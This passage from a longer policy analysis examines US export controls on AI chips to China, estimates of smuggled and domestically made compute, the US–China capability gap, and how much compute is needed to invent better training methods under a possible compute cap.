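| H200 | 100%, with more memory | US plan to approve sales, December 2025 |

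For four years, a Chinese company could also legally rent restricted chips in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of that route. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

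The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule combines the totals of sites that are networked to work as one. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations.

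The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies there. It also formally cancels most of the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, including its control on model parameters. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The policy could still change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between a bargain with China and strict enforcement, and predicts something in between.

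### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, and Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10^24. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Each chip therefore averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second, which is 35% of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers and 17% of its rated speed with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the computation.

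DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 around the H800's slow links between chips. They avoided methods that split a single calculation across several chips, because those need the fastest links, and they ran data transfers and calculations at the same time. V3 sends each token to a few specialised groups of parameters on different machines, and the engineers limited each token to four machines.

DeepSeek's training of V3 on H800 chips is weaker evidence against hardware controls than many people took it to be in early 2025. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so the 2022 rules had restricted something that good engineers could work around. Nvidia could also sell the H800 to China legally until 14 months before V3 came out. Matching the rated speed of DeepSeek's cluster with H20s would have taken about 13,700 chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem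 had never been money but was the embargo on advanced chips.

Still, V3 and its successors did a great deal with little compute. Epoch AI's data gives both training compute and scores on its capability index for some models:

| Model | Country | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | China | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | United States | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
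| Grok 4 (July 2025) | United States | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | United States | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | China | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored within about two points of Grok 3 with a hundredth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored within five points of GPT-5 with perhaps a fifteenth. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative. The totals also leave out the compute used to train any teacher model, which makes developers who learn from others' models look more efficient than they are.

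### Chinese models and Chinese chips in 2026

In 2026 more Chinese developers began training on Chinese chips, mostly Huawei's Ascend series. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that these chips did well at running models but struggled with training. The examples since 2026 began show how far developers have got:

| Model | Chinese chips | What they did |
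|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Later training, by a Huawei-led team |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 50,000, type not stated | All training |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All training |
| DeepSeek V5 | Ascend 950 | Main training, planned for 2027 |

The first entry comes from *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The Meituan and China Telecom examples come from *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times, which has an interest in presenting the shift as a success. The V5 plan is less certain because TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces it to a Chinese financial newspaper that cited industry sources.

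Even the Global Times article includes a complaint about shortages, from MiniMax founder Yan Junjie. In December he gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. The team had responded by redesigning the whole system so that only about 0.2% of the data enters some of the calculations. Yan said this and other changes had increased M4's overall efficiency 55-fold in two months.

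Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the strongest Chinese model of the summer. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report on K3 was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

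### The gap in months

Independent tests put K3 and other Chinese models further behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese developers took an average of seven months to match American models' scores on Epoch AI's index, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model solves a task with probability

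p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields such as mathematics and software engineering. It then looks up when an American model first had the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older.

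On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old. They differ from CAISI's results mainly because of the choice of tests. V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a public mathematics contest, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished programming test. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and unpublished tests are better evidence because developers can train on material resembling public ones. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a more modest estimate, placing V4 three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

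Later estimates of the lag are somewhat lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity it matched a model four months old. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts openly released models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) guesses that K3 is six months behind, with four as the minimum.

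| Estimate by | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Openly released models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 months |

All of these are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes them from a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader has recently sped up, the forecast time can be much longer than the measured gap. American progress did speed up in 2026, so a six-month gap now represents a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap could be up to nine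 months and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A percentage like this is hard to interpret, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test and very differently on a hard one, as V4 and GPT-5.5 did.

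### The gap in hardware

The hardware gap is much wider. Parrack's ratio of nine to one for total AI compute is close to the ratio of about eight to one implied by Epoch AI's figures. According to Epoch AI, 660,000 H100s were equivalent to about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's at the end of 2025, which gives China about 9%. The United States had about 75%, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data.

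The gap between American and Chinese compute is probably growing. According to the same report, the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are slow.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total compute. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled ones and those rented abroad, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another, without knowing that result, estimated how much compute Chinese users and developers need and reached 2.8 million. The second analyst acknowledges that errors in both estimates might have cancelled out.

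The ratio between individual companies varies more. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Smaller Chinese developers are much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the maker of GLM-5.2) combined.

### Smuggled chips

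Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about as much compute as xAI owned at the time. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI combined two methods. The first starts with indictments and press reports alleging that dealers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

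The second method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, who each sold anywhere from a few dozen chips to thousands. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 for the same period, well within Epoch AI's range.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In a newer, higher estimate, the research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That would power over a million H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts for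 each H100 and its share of the server.

If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, perfect enforcement would have made the controls noticeably more restrictive. Without the smuggled third of its compute, China would have had about 6% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and the United States would have had about twelve times as much as China.

### Chips made in China

Chinese factories make far too few chips to fill the gap left by export controls. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, mostly H800s and H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

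The main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. China's capacity to make processors is less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei could make millions of processors with a third of that capacity.

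Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce about 100 times as much compute as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

Critics of the controls say they push China to build its own chip industry, and Dalrymple cited China's progress towards independence as a reason to doubt that it would accept limits. The think tank IFP replies that the Chinese government will promote domestic chips whatever the United States sells, so American chips would add to China's total compute without displacing Chinese production. China's decision to restrict H20 imports supports IFP's view that the government will favor domestic chips, but it also means that China might not take all the chips on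 offer if the controls were lifted, and so might gain less compute from them.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of the controls can't be measured directly, because there is no way to observe how China would have developed AI with free access to chips after 2022. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show the earlier gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies also have less money than American ones, and would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in the year the Stanford report covers, and China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

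The controls also took effect gradually. Chinese companies could keep using the H800s they bought before October 2023 and the H20s they bought before April 2025, because chips work for years. Developers that needed more could rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026. The full effect of the 2022 rules may therefore only be appearing now, mixed with the effects of later changes.

Ideas cross borders more easily than chips. Chinese developers read American research, publish their own and distil American models. Inventing a new method may also need much less hardware than training a large model with it. If distillation closes part of the gap, the measured lag reflects how quickly followers can copy as much as what hardware they have.

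### Did the controls slow China?

The argument that export controls have delayed Chinese AI development starts from the shortage of compute. Chinese developers say they lack compute, and MiniMax's founder blames the shortage for a weaker model. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, although Chinese engineers have shown that they can get unusually good results from a given amount of compute. With several times as many chips, the same engineers would presumably have built stronger models. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the delay is or how much of it comes from the controls rather than a lack of money.

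The best evidence against the controls having delayed Chinese laboratories is that the gap has stayed steady. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both laboratories start from equally capable AI. If Chinese laboratories had progressed at the slower rate since the start of 2023, they would have fallen almost six months further behind each year, or about 20 months by mid-2026. Instead, the gap in mid-2026 was about six months, close to the average since 2023. Either compute matters less than the estimate assumes or something else compensated for the Chinese laboratories' smaller supply.

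Copying probably explains much of how Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leading companies. It would let a country with little hardware follow closely without being able to take the lead. If so, the Chinese record is a poor guide to how a compute cap would affect the leading companies, because they have nobody ahead of them to copy. A shortage could delay them by much more than the few months it might delay a follower.

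Other explanations fit the same record. Without the controls, the gap might have closed, in which case the steady lag is their effect. Or the controls might have been too easy to evade until recently to have much effect. The rules of November 2026 and the crackdown on distillation should help distinguish between these explanations, but if the gap grows over the next year, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

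### Training or deployment

The controls may limit how many people can use Chinese AI more than they limit its quality, because a developer trains a model once but has to run it for every customer. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so running it on 44 trillion tokens takes as much compute as its pre-training. A service processing a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in a month and a half.

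China already has enough compute for large training runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At 40% of rated speed, that site could reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Ascend chips are harder to train on, so a real run would probably take longer, but even three months would be practical.

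Parrack therefore argues that the main American advantage is in deployment. If the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses.

The controls may not mainly affect deployment. Ascend chips are better at running models than at training them, so China's own production relieves the deployment shortage first. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which would be surprising if Chinese companies could barely serve their customers. A deployment shortage also affects research, because serving customers, running experiments and reinforcement learning all compete for the same chips.

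The rule on rented chips may shift the burden of the export controls back towards training, because a large training run needs many connected chips, while a company can serve customers from many small, separate data centres, each below the line of about 760 H100s. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. It has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

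## How much compute it takes to invent better training methods

Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of chips with more efficient training methods. Finding such methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to see which ideas work. If the experiments need only a few chips, methods keep improving under a limit on compute, so the limit delays AI less than it seems to. If they need large clusters, the limit also slows the search for better methods.

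### The cost of 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from earlier versions. For each method, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used, which he could find for 23 of the methods.

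The transformer was among the methods that took the least compute to invent. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could repeat all their experiments in 28 hours.

| Method | Year | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
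|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| FlashAttention, which reduces data transfers within a chip | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
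| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only some parameters for each token | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these, like ZeRO, do the same mathematics in a more efficient order. The results are identical, so researchers don't need to train a whole model to check the method. But researchers may still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the developers of one 2021 method for splitting training across many chips used a cluster as fast as 485 H100s.

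Among the other methods, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Hardware speed per dollar rises only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also be spending more. But they may not need all this compute. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware also used more operations, which suggests that people run larger experiments when they can.

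### What a cap would have allowed

Barnett then asked how many of these methods researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. He considered one cap that limited total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (on the order of 10^21), and another that limited hardware to eight H100 GPUs. Each cap would still have allowed about half of the methods, so he concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

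A looser cap of 10^21 operations would have allowed 18 of the methods in his table, and a cap of 10^22 would have allowed 24. None took more than 4 × 10^23, so the ceiling of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty wouldn't have ruled out any of them.

But the methods that needed little compute are mostly old. Of the eight methods from 2024, seven took at least 6.6 × 10^22 operations and the other took 2.8 × 10^21. Barnett describes one form of cap that would allow each researcher or developer 10^21 operations a month. The transformer's experiments would have used 4% of one month's allowance, while DeepSeekMoE's would have used ten years' worth.

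The result for eight H100s is also less reliable than it looks, because it covers only the 23 methods whose hardware is known. Ten of the 13 omitted methods took more than 10^22 operations. Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 10^23 operations in a year, so six of the omitted methods would each have taken them more than a year.

### Which way the errors push

Barnett lists several other limits of his test, and they don't all point the same way:

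| What the test leaves out | How a real cap would compare with the test |
|---|---|
| Failed experiments and early trials | It would slow research more |
| Later checks that a method works in large models | It would slow research more |
| Earlier research that a method builds on | It would slow research more |
| Researchers running smaller experiments, stopping weak ones sooner or using their chips for longer | It would slow research less |
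| A shift towards ideas that need little compute | It would slow research less |
| Secret methods at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Unclear, though these companies work at the largest scales |
| Methods for training after pre-training | Unclear |

Failed experiments could be the largest omission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Published papers describe little of that work.

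Even large errors in the compute figures wouldn't change Barnett's count very much. A cap of 10^21 operations would have allowed 18 of the 36 methods at their published compute, 14 if every method really took ten times as much, and 24 if researchers could have managed with a tenth. The upward trend in compute matters more, because a cap that would have allowed half of the past methods may allow few of the next ones.

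Barnett projects that, if the trend continues, the median new method in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations to develop, excluding methods that use negligible compute. He also projects that the median hardware will be as fast as about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at these levels might slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

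SB 27 would leave the largest companies far more than that. Under a 15% cap, a company with as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025 could use about 99,000 H100-equivalents for research, enough to repeat the most compute-intensive experiments in Barnett's catalogue in under three hours. Such a cap would slow research by reducing how many ideas a company can test and how large the tests can be, but the company could still develop any of these methods.

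### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Barnett counts every method equally, whether it saves a little compute or a lot. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated the savings from individual methods. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large ones. They measure savings by compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute needed to reach a given performance without the method, divided by the compute needed with it.

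The researchers first estimated gains from published results. They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding different methods to each. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
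|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts, the design behind DeepSeekMoE | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
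| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.7 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention's gain is about 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

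Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model and made little difference in the larger one. This fits the idea that sparse attention helps only at larger scale, although neither test showed a gain. The larger model's reported gain of 0.96 is also inconsistent with its loss, which was lower with sparse attention (3.42) than without it (3.54). By the definition, the gain should be above 1.

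The benefit of the methods that were supposedly independent of model size also depended on it. Together, they saved much less compute in the larger model than in the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether the savings would keep shrinking, and neither model was fully trained, which would have taken about 600,000 steps.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but not stop it. Researchers could still find compute-independent methods, but the largest gains have come from compute-dependent ones.

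### How the transformer's advantage grows

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale over a wider range. In a revised version of their paper, they compare transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTM was the leading design for language models before the transformer. For both designs, they fitted the formula

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the part of the loss that no model can remove. A and α are constants for each design, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these values, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain roughly doubles each time compute increases tenfold.

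The transformer's estimated gain is about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, and 352-fold when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the figure used for 2023. The Chinchilla rule, which calls for model size and training data to grow at the same rate, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the other methods included multiply it by only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

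The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. At 10^16 operations, the whole period's progress might be only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected over ten years.

The other methods gave about the same gain at every size tested. A transformer without most of the improvements made after 2017 had an α of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Combining methods gave a total gain of only 7.9, below the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

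### Inventing a method and benefiting from it

Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress. They measure how much compute a method saves once developers apply it, whereas Barnett measures how much compute it took to invent, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict. The transformer took little compute to invent and already had a large advantage in 2017. A cap on experiments probably wouldn't have prevented its discovery, but a cap on training runs would have kept developers from getting most of its later benefits.

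Small experiments can also fail to reveal a good method. A team that could train only 50-million-parameter models would probably have dropped sparse attention. The Chinchilla rule is a better example. It corrected a 2020 rule that was wrong partly because it was based on tests of small models. The experiments behind the correction took about 10^23 operations, a hundred times what a GPT-2-sized cap would allow.

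The studies differ more directly on mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it halves the compute needed at every scale, while Sanderson and colleagues think its benefits depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supports the second view, citing two later studies that both found that the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ, with one finding a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20.

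Forethought also used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate progress with compute held constant. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew. For runs fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that progress would have come from the transformer itself.

If future methods follow the same pattern, a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. Forethought therefore sees less need for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty. But it thinks restricting research while training runs keep growing would be less effective than people assume. As runs grow, the advantage of a compute-dependent method becomes so large that researchers can see it even in a poor version of the method.

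### Better data

Better training data may explain much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

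This suggests that people with little hardware can make useful progress, since they can collect and filter data without training a large model. Only four of the 36 methods Barnett lists concern data or how to split it into tokens, so his list may understate what researchers could achieve under a compute cap.

However, Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from more data of mixed quality. They found that overall efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year, about half the standard estimate. They say this may be partly because their runs were too small to benefit from compute-dependent methods. Epoch AI thinks both data and scale matter, but that better data is the more likely explanation for recent progress, because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

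### Reinforcement learning

Barnett's catalogue leaves out reinforcement learning, and testing new methods for it can take a lot of compute. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The whole study would have taken almost six years on eight of these chips. Each test of a design choice took up to 16,000 chip-hours, or 83 days on eight chips.

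They found that some methods that look better in short runs do worse in long ones. To predict which methods will last, they fitted a curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, and C is the compute used so far. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises. Some changes only help a model reach its ceiling sooner, while others raise the ceiling. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

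Researchers can predict a training run's later results from the first part of the run. For their best method, Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 chip-hours to predict the results at 100,000, and the prediction was close. Under a compute cap, this would let a company reject weak methods without finishing every test. But 50,000 chip-hours is still a lot of compute, and this kind of prediction works best when training is stable.

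It is unclear whether reinforcement learning is compute-dependent. Forethought thinks it probably is, because a model has to solve some problems correctly before training can reward it for doing so. Small models also tend to stop improving at a lower level of performance. Nobody has measured reinforcement learning's compute-equivalent gain at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

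### AI systems that run the experiments

AI agents can now propose training methods, write the code and run the tests. If they become good at choosing experiments, they could find more improvements with the same chips. The evidence so far is mixed on how much the agents benefit from extra compute.

*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research agent that steadily improved at machine-learning competitions as it got more compute. With eight chips, it could run about eight times as many experiments as with one. But *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent did not consistently improve when it was moved from Nvidia A6000 workstation chips to eight H100s. The average score an automated reviewer gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent's main weakness was in designing experiments, and faster chips didn't fix that.

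Agents also struggle to allocate limited compute well. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents had to divide a fixed amount of compute among experiments of different sizes, as researchers under a cap would. They generally did worse than when they had less freedom. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) finds that letting an agent reason for longer helps with easier training tasks. On the hardest task, the agent used about 14 million more tokens but solved only one more problem, which could have been chance. It mostly refined its first strategy, although it needed a different one.

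*ComputeWise* (November 2026) measures how much chip time agents waste. Eight models from leading laboratories used only 52% of their chip time for work needed to find the answer. Another 22% went to unnecessary runs, and the chips sat idle for the remaining 26%. Eliminating all this waste would nearly double the useful work done on the same hardware, almost enough to offset a cap that halved a company's research compute. Simple fixes didn't remove the waste, but a company short of chips would have a strong reason to keep trying.

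Agents may be most useful for finding methods that a compute cap hardly restricts. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to work especially well for compute-independent methods, because agents can test many of them in small, parallel experiments. Patel and Han cite a similar point from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that automated researchers could test many improvements to data in the same way. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) gives an early example on a single chip, in which an agent did better than human experts by repeatedly editing a small model's training code. Stopping unpromising runs early made its search up to 2.4 times as efficient.

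## Stopping new chips while the older ones keep running

Suppose factories stopped delivering AI chips on 1 January 2027, but owners could keep using the ones they had. MIRI's draft treaty would allow governments to limit production to replacements and modest growth, and would move most installed chips into monitored sites. A cutoff would limit production more strictly but put no restrictions on existing chips. It would be easier to enforce than inspections because so few factories make advanced chips. But developers could keep training models and looking for better methods with a very large stock of hardware.

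### The installed stock

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running by then. The stock roughly tripled during 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 2.6-fold growth over the past year. At that rate, the stock will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

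Most of this hardware is new. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to about 18 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and October 2025, 62% of them in 2025.

| Chips | Share of computing power sold |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 35% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800 and H20) | 26% |
| Google TPUs | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 10% |
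| AMD | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 4% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 2% |

The 2% in the last row is about a million chips. The estimates begin in 2022, so they leave out the A100s Nvidia sold before then and its V100, which dates from 2017.

The date of a cutoff matters a great deal, since one a year earlier would have left the world with 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 52 million. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than all the chips in the table's data up to the end of 2023.

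### Room to grow without new chips

A cutoff would not immediately stop the leading companies from adding compute, because others use most of the existing supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of those in operation. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest had uses such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media, running smaller developers' models, and serving cloud customers.

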